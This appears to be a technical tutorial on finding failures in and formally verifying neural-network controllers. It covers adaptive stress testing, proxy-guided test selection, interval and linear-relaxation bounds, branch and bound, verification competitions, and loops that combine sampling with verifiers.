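When the input is a sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind, adaptive stress testing trains a second learner to choose them. At each step the learner picks a disturbance, and the simulator advances and returns the disturbance's probability and whether a failure has occurred. The aim is to find the most likely failure, because extreme disturbances can make even a good controller fail. For example, almost any car will hit a pedestrian who leaps in front of it.

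The learner's reward is usually the sum of the log probabilities of its disturbances, plus a term for the outcome. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the standard version, in which the outcome term is typically zero for a failure and minus the miss distance otherwise.

If these terms are badly balanced, a safe run can score higher than a crash. Suppose each step of a ten-step run is calm with probability 0.99 or gusty with probability 0.01, and two gusts cause a crash. A crash with two gusts scores 2 ln 0.01 + 8 ln 0.99 = −9.3, while a calm run that misses the obstacle by 5 metres scores −0.1 − 5 = −5.1. A fixed penalty of 100 for every run without a failure makes the crash score higher. But until the learner has found a crash, every run carries the same penalty, and the calm ones may still score best.

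In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) note that a learner rewarded for likely disturbances may choose only likely ones and never find a failure. They used go-explore, an algorithm that stores states it has reached and resumes exploring from them. In a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, go-explore found failures that other reinforcement learning methods missed, without using the distance between car and pedestrian as a guide.

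The approach has also helped to test a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision. The researchers reported these to the developers, and the results became part of the system's certification case.

### Testing an expensive system with the help of a cheap one

Tests on a real robot cost far more than tests in a simulator, but a failure in the simulator may not happen on the robot. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a cheap system, the proxy, to choose tests for an expensive one, the target. It scores each run by severity and counts a run as a failure when its severity reaches a threshold.

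A surrogate trained on the target's results predicts severity, and proxy results from similar scenarios correct the prediction. Around a candidate, the method takes n scenarios that have both a surrogate prediction and a proxy result, plus k more with only a proxy result. The corrected estimate is

average prediction + β · (average of the k extra proxy results − average of the n paired ones).

Suppose the surrogate predicts an average severity of 0.5 and the proxy averages 0.4 on the same four scenarios. Sixteen more proxy runs average 0.6, so the four scenarios were probably milder than typical ones nearby. With β = 0.8, the estimate rises to 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.66.

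The factor β depends on the correlation ρ between the predictions and the proxy results. Even with unlimited proxy runs, the correction can reduce the estimate's variance by at most a fraction ρ², which is 25% when ρ is 0.5 and about 2% when ρ is 0.15. It does not change any bias in the surrogate.

To reward diversity, the method groups the scenarios already tested on the target into clusters. It then scores each candidate by how much knowing its cluster, if it has one, would reduce uncertainty about whether testing it would explore a new region. This quantity is the mutual information between the two. Parashar and colleagues describe the score as favouring candidates that lie between clusters or far from all of them. By their formula, though, the score falls back towards zero at very large distances, where the candidate is almost certainly new and almost no uncertainty remains. The search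 therefore tends to expand outwards from the tested scenarios.

In each round, the method keeps the candidates with the highest diversity scores and discards those whose estimated severity is below the threshold. It then groups the remaining candidates into as many clusters as there are tests in the batch and runs the candidate nearest each cluster's centre.

The team tried the method on four tasks:

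- **Driving.** The target was a closed-loop simulation and the proxy an open-loop playback of recorded scenarios, each encoded as 384 numbers. After 20 random tests and 150 chosen ones, the failure share was 32%, compared with about 22% for random sampling.
- **Walking robot.** The target was a real four-legged robot following speed commands, and the proxy was a simulation with a different controller. With 10 random and 20 chosen tests, 60% were failures, compared with 50% for BAMS, an earlier method based on a Gaussian process. For the most severe failures, the shares were 20% and 0%.
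- **Grasping.** A robot arm had to pick up a can in two simulators with different visuals. The method found scenes in which the arm succeeded in the proxy and failed in the target.
- **Vehicle detection.** The target used real road images and the proxy used synthetic copies of them.

Parashar and colleagues claim that their method finds up to twice as many failures as the baselines, but the gain in the driving task was closer to 1.5 times. Failures in that task were also common enough for random sampling to find one in every four or five tests, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would find one-in-a-million failures. The robot comparison used only two repetitions. Some of the robot's failures occurred because it came close to the boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it, so they may reflect the size of the area more than the controller.

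The vehicle-detection task shows what each component contributed. Spread is based on the distances between the failures found.

| Version | Failures, severity at least 0.5 | Failures, severity at least 0.7 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| No proxy correction | 17% | 1% | 0.72 |
| No clustering within batches | 22% | 1% | 0.58 |
| No diversity score | 30% | 2% | 0.60 |
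| Neither clustering nor diversity score | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |
| Diversity score alone | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |

Removing both diversity components produced the most failures at the lower threshold, but those failures were also the closest together. The proxy correction clearly helped in this task, where the correlation was about 0.5. In the driving task, the correlation was only about 0.15, and the version without the correction found slightly more failures (35% versus 32%), though they were slightly less spread out.

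### Finding the same failure again

A search that continues after its first failure tends to return to the same place. Suppose the deepest failure found so far has a margin of −2, and the surrogate gives an untested area a mean of 0 and an uncertainty of 1. With κ = 1.96, the untested area scores −1.96. The known failure scores −2 or lower however many times the tester repeats it, so the search never leaves, and it may find many failures that all have the same cause. Ghosh and colleagues increase κ as the tests accumulate, which eventually gives the untested area the lower score.

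Another remedy is to add a penalty that fades with distance from known failures. A penalty of 1 would raise the known failure's score to about −1 and send the next test elsewhere. The tester has to choose how far the penalty reaches. If it is too narrow, the search finds the same failure again a short distance away, and if it is too wide, it can hide a separate failure nearby.

Clustering keeps a batch from concentrating in one region, as in the vehicle-detection task, but it relies on distances that reflect real differences between scenarios, as Parashar and colleagues acknowledge. Two scenarios with similar encodings can fail for different reasons.

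Restarting from different inputs helps searches that move step by step, such as sensitivity-guided search, but few of the restarts may end in small failure regions. If each restart has a 5% chance of ending in a particular region, the probability that 20 independent restarts all miss it is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Reserving a fixed share of tests for random inputs protects against a misleading surrogate or predictor. For estimating failure rates, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and guided testing side by side, which takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. But a small random share gives only weak protection. If 100 of 1,000 tests are random, they have an 18% chance of hitting the toy problem's unsafe box. If 500 are random, the chance is 63%.

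### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found a failure if one existed. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the controller has a failure in the input set. If the search detects existing failures 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 5%. If it detects them only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 44%.

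Weak searches sometimes find no failures in unsafe controllers. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting poses that had made the agent fall during training. For one humanoid agent, this found no failures because the agent had learned to handle those poses. The search guided by the failure predictor needed at most 56 episodes on average to find a failure in any of the five agents. In one of the trials by Ghosh and colleagues on the sine and cosine function, the search with a single surrogate settled on a safe input, even though the function is negative for some inputs.

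Sometimes the search fails because the system cannot reach the target state. Goyal and colleagues sampled 200 target states from a box around the states that one system could reach, and their search reached 137. In most of the failures, the search ended at the edge of the set of allowed starting states, which suggests that the system could not reach many of those targets from any allowed start. With a tighter estimate of the reachable states, the success rate was much higher.

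Ghosh and colleagues give a condition under which a search that finds no failures counts as verification. If the lowest pessimistic margin over the whole input set is above zero, the controller is safe everywhere with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee requires a known limit on how sharply each part of the requirement can vary, measured by a norm tied to the kernel. A narrow unsafe region can make the requirement vary more sharply than the limit allows, and simulations alone cannot confirm that the limit is right. The tester must also find the true minimum of the pessimistic margin, which is hard when there are many inputs.

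Without such a limit, a tester can measure how well a search finds failures by running it on controllers with known failures, such as versions from earlier in training or copies with deliberate faults. If the search misses many of those failures, finding none in the final controller is weak evidence that it is safe. A high detection rate is more reassuring, but it may overestimate how well the search works on the final controller, because a weak controller's failures are usually larger and easier to find than those that survive training.

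## What a verifier returns for a region of inputs

Unlike a search, a verifier can sometimes prove that a region of inputs contains no failures. The user gives it the network's weights, a requirement and the region, usually a box with a lower and upper limit for each input. The verifier then returns one of three verdicts: proved safe, counterexample found, or unknown.

### What each verdict means

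"Proved safe" means that every input in the region meets the requirement. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, but only for this network, region and requirement. It does not cover an input just outside the region, or the same network after more training.

When a verifier returns "counterexample found", it also provides a specific input that violates the requirement. Anyone can check this input by running the network once. The counterexample proves that the region is not entirely safe, but it doesn't show how much of the region is unsafe.

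"Unknown" means that the verifier proved neither that the region is safe nor that it contains an unsafe input. It may have run out of time, or its method may have been too coarse. The user knows no more about the region's safety than before.

A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe region safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether a region is safe or unsafe. A sound verifier that often returns "unknown" is still useful, because any region it calls safe is safe.

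The main annual contest between verifiers rewards this kind of caution. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown" or a time-out, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so one mistake cancels 15 correct results. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it. Proofs can't be checked as simply, although the organisers hope eventually to require them in written form.

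### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

The simplest way to reason about a whole region is to push a range of values through the network. A small example shows how this works and where it goes wrong. ReLU, the most common building block in these networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

on the region from 0 to 1, with the requirement that f(x) is at most 0.6. Up to x = 0.5 the second term is zero, so f(x) = x. Beyond that, both terms grow at the same rate and f stays at 0.5. The true maximum is 0.5, so the requirement holds everywhere with a margin of at least 0.1.

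Interval bounds reach a different result:

1. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
2. x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. The difference lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1.

The upper bound of 1 is above 0.6, so it doesn't prove safety. No counterexample exists either, so the verifier returns "unknown".

The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two terms as independent. The function f could equal 1 only if x were 1 in the first term and 0.5 or less in the second.

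### Branch and bound

Smaller regions give tighter bounds, so the verifier can split the region and try again. On the left half, from 0 to 0.5, the second term is always zero and the first is at most 0.5. The upper bound is therefore 0.5, which proves this half safe.

On the right half, consider a cell from a to a + w. The first term is at most a + w and the second is at least a − 0.5, so the upper bound is

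(a + w) − (a − 0.5) = 0.5 + w.

A cell passes only if it is at most 0.1 wide. Five equal cells would do, but a verifier that keeps halving needs eight:

| Cell width | Cells in the right half | Upper bound on f | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | Unknown |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | Unknown |
| 0.125 | 4 | 0.625 | Unknown |
| 0.0625 | 8 | 0.5625 | Proved safe |

This procedure is called branch and bound. It took 17 bound calculations, including the first attempt and the left half, to prove a property that is obvious from a sketch of the function.

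The network was equally safe at every stage, and only the bounds changed. An "unknown" result therefore means that the bounds were too loose, not that the region is dangerous. If the requirement were f ≤ 0.45, the interval for the full region would still be −0.5 to 1, which is also inconclusive, but a single run at x = 0.5 would show that the requirement is false.

One set of tasks in the 2026 competition shows the same thing with larger networks. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes, so any difference between the verdicts on the two versions comes from the difficulty of verification.

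Branch and bound also gets slower as the true margin shrinks. If the requirement were f ≤ 0.51, cells in the right half could be at most 0.01 wide, so the verifier would need at least 50 of them. If it were f ≤ 0.5, which holds with no margin, branch and bound with interval bounds would keep splitting cells forever.

### Keeping track of x

Linear relaxation avoids much of this splitting by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x, where interval bounds use only fixed numbers. In the example, ReLU(x) is simply x on the whole region. The second neuron has a kink, so the verifier puts a line underneath it:

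ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ α(x − 0.5), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

Subtracting this from x gives

f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 0.5) = (1 − α)x + 0.5α,

which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 1, no better than intervals. A slope of 0.8 gives 0.6, which is just enough, and a slope of 1 gives the exact maximum of 0.5. The right slope thus proves the whole region safe without a single split.

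Finding good slopes is a large part of how modern verifiers work. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, adjusts them by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step method used to train networks. Each kinked neuron adds some error, so in a large network even the best slopes may leave the bound too loose, and the verifier then has to split the problem into smaller parts.

The verifier can split a neuron instead of the input region. In the example, splitting on the sign of the neuron's input, x − 0.5, gives two cases, which are enough to solve the problem exactly. If x − 0.5 is negative or zero, then f(x) = x ≤ 0.5. If it is positive, then f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

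The choice of what to split considerably affects running time. Davis (2026) reports consistent speed-ups from lookahead, which examines the effect of candidate splits before choosing one. The α,β-CROWN team has also developed a way to remove parts of a cell that the verifier can already rule out. The team says in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that this can reduce running time by more than half when verifying stability certificates for controllers.

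### Exact constraint solving

An exact solver searches for an input that violates the requirement. It encodes the network as equations and inequalities, adds the negation of the requirement, and checks whether any input satisfies them all.

For the example, let y stand for ReLU(x − 0.5), and let d be a switch that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. The constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x − 0.5, y ≤ 0.5d, y ≤ (x − 0.5) + 0.5(1 − d), x − y > 0.6.

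With d = 0, y must be zero and x at most 0.5, so x − y cannot exceed 0.6. With d = 1, y must equal x − 0.5, so x − y is 0.5. Neither value of d allows a solution, which proves the requirement. If there had been a solution, the solver would have returned its value of x as a counterexample.

Such a solver is complete, but it may have to consider a great many switch settings. Each network in ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that researchers often use as a test, has 300 neurons, which allows up to 2^300 settings, or about 10^90. Most are impossible or easy to rule out in groups, so a good solver never checks them individually. Even so, the original verification runs on these networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

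Verification tools start with methods that take little compute. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first tests a fixed number of sampled inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes loose bounds, then tighter ones, and uses exact analysis only when those fail.

### Why larger problems take so much longer

Deciding whether a region contains an unsafe input is NP-hard for ReLU networks. This means that a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast method.

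In the 2026 competition's SAT ReLU tasks, each network encodes a logic puzzle with up to 100 true-or-false variables and up to five clauses per variable. The network has one input per variable, and a counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast on such networks would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly. A puzzle with 100 variables and 500 clauses has 2^100 possible assignments, though its network needs only 700 hidden neurons.

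NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular trained controller may still be easy to verify. Finding every unsafe input is even harder than deciding whether one exists.

The number of inputs most affects verifiers that split the input region. Cutting each of the lidar robot's 17 inputs into ten slices would make 10^17 cells, as many as the points in a test grid with ten values per input. Verifiers often need far fewer cells because they split unevenly and don't divide a large cell further if it passes. But for image networks with thousands of inputs, splitting every input even once is infeasible. The verifier PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of large ones.

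### Closed-loop proofs

The methods so far check a single evaluation of the network. To prove a closed-loop property, the verifier starts with a set of states, bounds the actions the controller might take there, and uses equations for the environment to bound the states that could follow. It repeats this for every time step and checks that none of the resulting sets contains a failure state.

The excess that carries over from one step to the next can grow quickly. Suppose the controller's action is u = −0.5x and the next state is x + u. Every state halves at each step, so states between −1 and 1 end up within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. Interval bounds put u between −0.5 and 0.5. They ignore that u depends on x, so they put the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. The range grows by half at each step, and after ten steps it runs from about −58 to 58.

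Keeping x in the formula fixes this example, since x − 0.5x = 0.5x. CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN for closed loops, applies the same idea to harder systems. It combines linear bounds on the controller with Taylor models, which describe the environment's behaviour by a polynomial plus an error interval. Each step still adds some error, so long runs remain difficult.

The proof also depends on the equations used to model the system. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers a competition for closed-loop verifiers. One task uses nine small networks that advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. The pilot can follow most of the advice with any of several accelerations, so a verifier called CORA fixed the pilot's choice in advance. With the same networks and starting states, including an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved the system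 safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a counterexample if the pilot always picks the one that brings the two aircraft closer together.

### What current tools can verify

Marzari and colleagues compared how long verification tools took to check sensor-noise requirements for reinforcement-learning policies. The policies were fully connected ReLU networks for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu, but on the other policies, tools that propagate bounds consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of requirements grew. α,β-CROWN was among the tools that scaled best.

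α,β-CROWN did even better in the 2026 competition, whose main track had 3,373 tasks, each with its own time limit. It solved 3,164 (94%), producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, indicate roughly what branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple looks for counterexamples by following gradients, then tries linear relaxation once, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Some of the gap may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Still, most of the counterexamples were evidently easy to find, while most of the proofs required computing bounds more than once.

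The 94% is not the chance that a verifier will settle a question about your own controller, because the participants vote on which tasks enter the main track and can tune their tools for those tasks. On a harder collection of 60,000 image-robustness questions, α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on 5% of the questions overall and on 14% of those for one of the six networks. The networks' developers had trained them specifically to make proofs easier.

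Network size can also give the wrong impression, because the largest networks usually come with the smallest regions:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Region to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Parts of the state space |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Within 1/255 per pixel of one image |
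| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 | Changes to one or more pixels of one image |

A proof for VGG-16 covers variations of a single photograph. Verifying a controller usually means checking its whole input set, and the tasks closest to that involve networks with a few thousand parameters and at most six inputs.

Closed-loop verifiers handle even smaller problems. The 2026 ARCH-COMP category had four tools and 12 tasks, with up to 12 state variables. On 23 variants of these tasks, CORA returned 14 proofs, seven counterexamples and two unknowns. CORA checks a simulated failure with reachability analysis before accepting it as a counterexample, because numerical errors in the simulation could produce a false one.

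| Task | State variables | Controller | CORA's verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, 5 s | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | Proved safe | 3 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | 12 | 3 hidden layers of 64 | Proved | 33 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training, 6 s | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 64 | Proved | 412 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training, 6 s | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 64 | Proved | 2 s |
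| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 256 | Unknown | 95 s |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard these systems are to verify. The quadrotor has three times as many as the docking spacecraft, but it runs for 50 control steps from a fairly small set of starting states, with six variables starting at exactly zero. The two navigation controllers are the same size, yet the standard one took about 180 times as long to verify and needed repeated splitting. The other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, which made its behaviour easier to bound.

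Some proofs also cover a smaller region than their label suggests. CORA verified the cart-pole task only after shrinking the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves 0.4^4, or about 2.6%, of the original volume.

In the docking task, a reinforcement-learning controller must keep a spacecraft below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. The controller's simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set computed by CORA kept growing until it was too large for CORA to prove anything.

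## Pairing the sampler with the verifier

A search can find a failure quickly, but it can't prove that a region has none. A verifier can prove this, but it may take hours on a region that a few test runs would have shown to be unsafe. Alternating between the two avoids much of this wasted work, because test results help determine which regions are worth trying to verify, and the search can skip regions already proven safe.

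### The combined loop

The tester keeps a list of unresolved regions, which starts as the whole input set or a coarse grid of cells, and a record of every test so far. Each round then goes like this:

1. Take a region from the list and run a few tests in it.
2. If a test fails, record the failing input, split the region and put the pieces back on the list.
3. If every test passes, call the verifier on the region.
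4. If the verdict is "proved safe", take the region off the list and remove its inputs from the pool of candidate tests.
5. If the verdict is "counterexample found", run the controller on that input, add the result to the test data and split the region.
6. If the verdict is "unknown", split the region, or set it aside as unresolved if it has reached a minimum size.
7. Refit the surrogate to all the results and use it to choose the next tests and the next region.

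The loop ends when the list is empty or the budget runs out.

### Testing before proving

Suppose a test takes a millisecond and a verifier call on a region takes ten seconds. Forty tests in that region then take 0.04 seconds, and a single failure makes the call unnecessary, since no sound verifier could prove the region safe. Forty random tests will almost certainly find a failure if 20% of the region is unsafe, but if only 0.1% is unsafe, all forty pass 96% of the time and the verifier is still needed. The saving shrinks for closed-loop properties, where a single test may take minutes.

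*Generating probabilistic safety guarantees for neural network controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The verifier lists every advisory that a network could give somewhere in a cell. If there is more than one, it splits the cell, and it keeps splitting until each piece has only one possible advisory or reaches a minimum size.

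The "informed split" method runs the network at the corners of the cell before calling the verifier. If two corners produce different advisories, the cell needs splitting anyway, so the method skips the call. It also uses the corners to choose which input to split, ruling out an input if the advisory never changes between corners that differ only in that input.

| Splitting method | Other aircraft's vertical speed fixed | Full problem |
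|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid of the smallest cells | 235.5 s | about 16,000 s (estimate) |
| Split every input at its midpoint | 21.9 s | 2,500 s |
| Informed split | 5.5 s | 656 s |

On the full problem, adaptive splitting was about six times as fast as the uniform grid, and the corner tests made it nearly four times faster again.

Matching corners don't prove that the whole cell has the same advisory, because a different one may still occur inside. The verifier therefore checks every cell that the method accepts, and the corner tests only reduce the number of verifier calls. The tests also become impractical as inputs are added. These networks have four inputs, so a cell has 16 corners, but a cell for the lidar robot's 17 inputs would have 131,072. Katz and colleagues suggest using the network's gradients to choose the cuts when there are many inputs.

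### Where to cut and what to verify first

Failing tests often lie close together. The tester can draw a box around such a cluster and have the verifier try to prove that every input inside it fails. The tester can then draw a slightly larger box and have the verifier try to prove that every input in the cell outside that box is safe. To do this, the tester can split the outer region into boxes, four with two inputs or at most 34 with 17 inputs.

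Test results also help choose where to cut a cell that the verifier would otherwise halve. Suppose a cell runs from 0.3 to 0.4 in distance and contains an unsafe box from 0.32 to 0.37. A cut at 0.35 goes through the unsafe box, so neither half is safe. Halving again separates out only one safe quarter, from 0.375 to 0.4. Two cuts at 0.315 and 0.375, each between a failing test and the nearest passing one, would separate out 40% of the width as safe.

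Samples can also show which cells still need splitting. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) describes a method for bounding a network's outputs. The method runs the network on many sampled inputs and records the range of the outputs. If the verifier's bounds for a cell lie inside that range, splitting the cell further could not tighten the overall bounds, so the method does not split it.

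For example, in the two-neuron network from the previous section, samples that include x = 0 and x = 1 give outputs from 0 to 0.5. The interval bounds for the left half of the region are also 0 to 0.5, so that half needs no splitting. The bounds for the right half are 0 to 1. This upper bound is 0.5 too high, so the method splits the right half in two. Each new piece has bounds of 0.25 to 0.75 and still needs splitting.

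*Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (2020) refines this method by always splitting the cell whose bounds extend furthest beyond the sampled range, and reports tighter bounds for the same amount of computation. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) extends the rule to closed loops, where a cell of starting states needs no more splitting only if its bounds stay within the simulated range at every time step. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) works backwards from a target set and guides the splits with an estimate of the states that lead to it. It limits the number of pieces and sets a minimum volume for each.

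All of these methods use the samples only to choose where to apply the verifier. If the samples are unrepresentative, the bounds may be looser than necessary, but they still hold.

### What the choice of regions changes

A proof that a region is safe holds whether the tester chose the region with a grid, a surrogate model or a guess. The proof covers every input in the region, so it doesn't depend on the inputs being drawn at random.

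The percentage proved within a time budget, however, depends on the order in which the tester tries the cells, even with the same controller and verifier. Suppose 92 of 100 cells take 30 seconds each to prove, the other eight time out after ten minutes each, and the tester has one hour. If the tester starts with the easy cells, it proves 92% of the area in 46 minutes. If it starts with the hard ones, it spends the whole hour on six time-outs and proves nothing.

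A surrogate's predicted margins can be used to choose which regions to verify first. Branch and bound needs more splits where the true margin is small, so regions with a large predicted margin are usually quicker to prove safe. A tester who cares more about finding failures than about the percentage proved safe would start testing where the predicted margin is smallest.

The splits can matter even more than the order. After listing the possible advisories in each cell, Katz and colleagues computed an upper bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision. They assumed the worst possible advisory in each cell and the worst cell each random outcome could lead to. Large cells therefore make the bound very pessimistic. To reduce this effect, they also split a cell if the bounds for the cells it might lead to differed by more than a threshold.

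| Splitting rule | Cells | Time | Highest collision bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory boundaries only | 340,000 | 157 s | 100% |
| Also next-cell differences above 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 100% |
| Above 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 37.2% |
| Above 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 3.05% |
| Also differences between possible advisories | 12 million | 6,336 s | 2.68% |

These results are for the simplified problem, with the other aircraft descending at 90 feet per second. The bound fell from 100%, which is no guarantee, to less than 3%, although the networks never changed. Even the last partition used about 5% as many cells as a uniform grid of its smallest cells would.

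On the full problem, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. It showed that the collision probability is at most 6.05% from any state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. This worst-case bound is based on a deliberately harsh assumption that pilots accelerate against the advisory 20% of the time, so it isn't a forecast of real collisions.

### Sending tests where there is no proof

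Proofs also make the remaining tests more effective. Suppose we divide the toy problem's unit square into 100 equal cells and the verifier proves 92 of them safe. One of the eight unresolved cells contains the whole unsafe box.

The box covers 0.002 of the square but 0.002 / 0.01 = 20% of its cell. With 40 random tests in each unresolved cell, only the 40 in that cell can hit the box, so

probability that all of them miss = 0.8^40 ≈ 0.013%.

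The same 320 tests spread at random over the whole square would miss with probability 0.998^320, or about 53%.

Nearly all of this improvement comes from dropping the proved cells. If the tester spread the 320 tests at random across all eight unresolved cells, without giving each cell a fixed share, the chance of missing would still be only 0.975^320, or about 0.03%.

Seven of these eight cells are safe, but the tests belong there because the proofs have ruled out failures everywhere else. The benefit depends on how much the verifier can prove. If it had proved only 20 of the 100 cells safe, 320 random tests over the other 80 would miss the box about 45% of the time, hardly better than with no proofs.

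An acquisition rule such as straddle fits easily into this scheme. The tester scores only the inputs in unresolved regions and keeps some random tests in each of them, in case the surrogate's predictions there are wrong despite low estimated uncertainty.

### Keeping an account of the area

The tester can track progress by dividing the input set's area into proved safe, known unsafe and unresolved. A region counts as known unsafe only if the verifier proves that the margin is negative at every input in it. A single failing test does not add to the known unsafe area, because a point has no area.

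In the example, we would expect eight of the 40 tests in the failing cell to fail. The smallest box around eight random points in the unsafe box covers about 60% of it on average, or 0.12% of the square. Suppose the verifier proves that every input in this inner box fails, and that the cell is safe outside a larger box of 0.06 by 0.05, which covers 0.3% of the square. The seven cells without failures are cut into quarters, and the verifier proves 24 of the 28 quarters safe.

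| After this step | Proved safe | Known unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass over the 100 cells | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Quartering the seven cells without failures | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Proofs for the two boxes in the failing cell | 98.7% | 0.12% | 1.18% |

The unsafe share of the square must now be between 0.12% and 0.12% + 1.18% = 1.3%, and the true share is 0.2%. These bounds require no statistical assumptions, but they apply to the share of area, not to the failure rate in use.

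Earlier entries in the record stay valid as the loop splits other regions. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trains controllers along with proofs of stability, and its verifier can also adjust two constants in the condition it is checking during a run without rechecking the subproblems it has already proved. If the controller changes, however, the record has to be rebuilt from scratch.

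Some studies use "unsafe" more loosely. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a shield, a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces unsafe ones. Because checking every action is slow, the method divides the input set and switches the shield off in regions where the verifier has proved the controller safe.

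The method starts with ε-ProVe, which samples inputs in each region and splits regions until it can label them safe or unsafe. Marabou, an exact verifier, then checks only the regions labelled safe. If it finds a counterexample in a region, that region joins the unsafe set. Each region in the unsafe set contains at least one failure, but most of it may be safe. In the unit square, this convention would count the whole failing cell as unsafe, although the cell's area is five times the true unsafe area.

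This error is harmless for a shield because it only makes the shield run more often than necessary. Corsi and colleagues enlarge the unsafe set on purpose. In one task, Particle World, they had about 60,000 small unsafe regions per controller, and looking up the current input among them was slow, so they merged neighbouring regions, including some safe space between them.

Particle World has eight inputs, and the robot must never step further towards an obstacle than the measured distance to it. For five trained controllers, ε-ProVe took 4 to 8 minutes and Marabou took 1.4 to 2.3 hours. With the shield always on, the controllers took 31 to 40 times as long to run as they did without it. Switching it off in the proved regions reduced this to 13 to 22 times. The shield still ran on 29 to 45% of steps, but when always on it had changed only 5 to 11% of actions, so much of the remaining checking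 was probably unnecessary.

On a second task, robot navigation with lidar, the shield ran on 1 to 3% of steps for three of the five controllers and on 53% and 62% for the other two. The team skipped the Marabou stage for this task to save time, so the regions without a shield had only a statistical guarantee and count as unresolved.

In the published pseudocode, a region moves to the unsafe set only if the verifier finds a counterexample. If a query timed out at the three-hour limit, a literal implementation would therefore leave the region in the safe set. A tester who wants the full guarantee should keep the shield on for every region the verifier hasn't proved safe.

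### Counterexamples as training data

A counterexample from the verifier is useful because it may come from a small unsafe region that random tests would miss. The tester runs the controller on it and adds the measured margin to the surrogate's data.

But these counterexamples are a biased sample of the unsafe region, because a solver stops at the first violation it finds and a similar query is likely to end nearby. In the toy example, 2.5% of the space in the unresolved cells is unsafe, so the 320 tests there should include eight failures on average. If the tester then added 100 counterexamples from one corner of the box, failures would make up 108 of the 420 points, or 26%. A surrogate trained on these pass/fail labels could predict far too many failures.

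Clusters can also distort a Gaussian process that learns from margins. Many pairs of almost identical inputs with almost identical margins can make the function look smoother than it is, which raises the estimated length scale. The Gaussian process may then be too confident where there are few tests.

One simple precaution is to record which points came from the verifier and thin out the clusters before fitting. Another is to keep mixing in random points. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) does this when training a controller. It takes a fixed share of each set of training points from a stored collection, favouring points with higher weights, and draws the rest uniformly from the allowed starting states.

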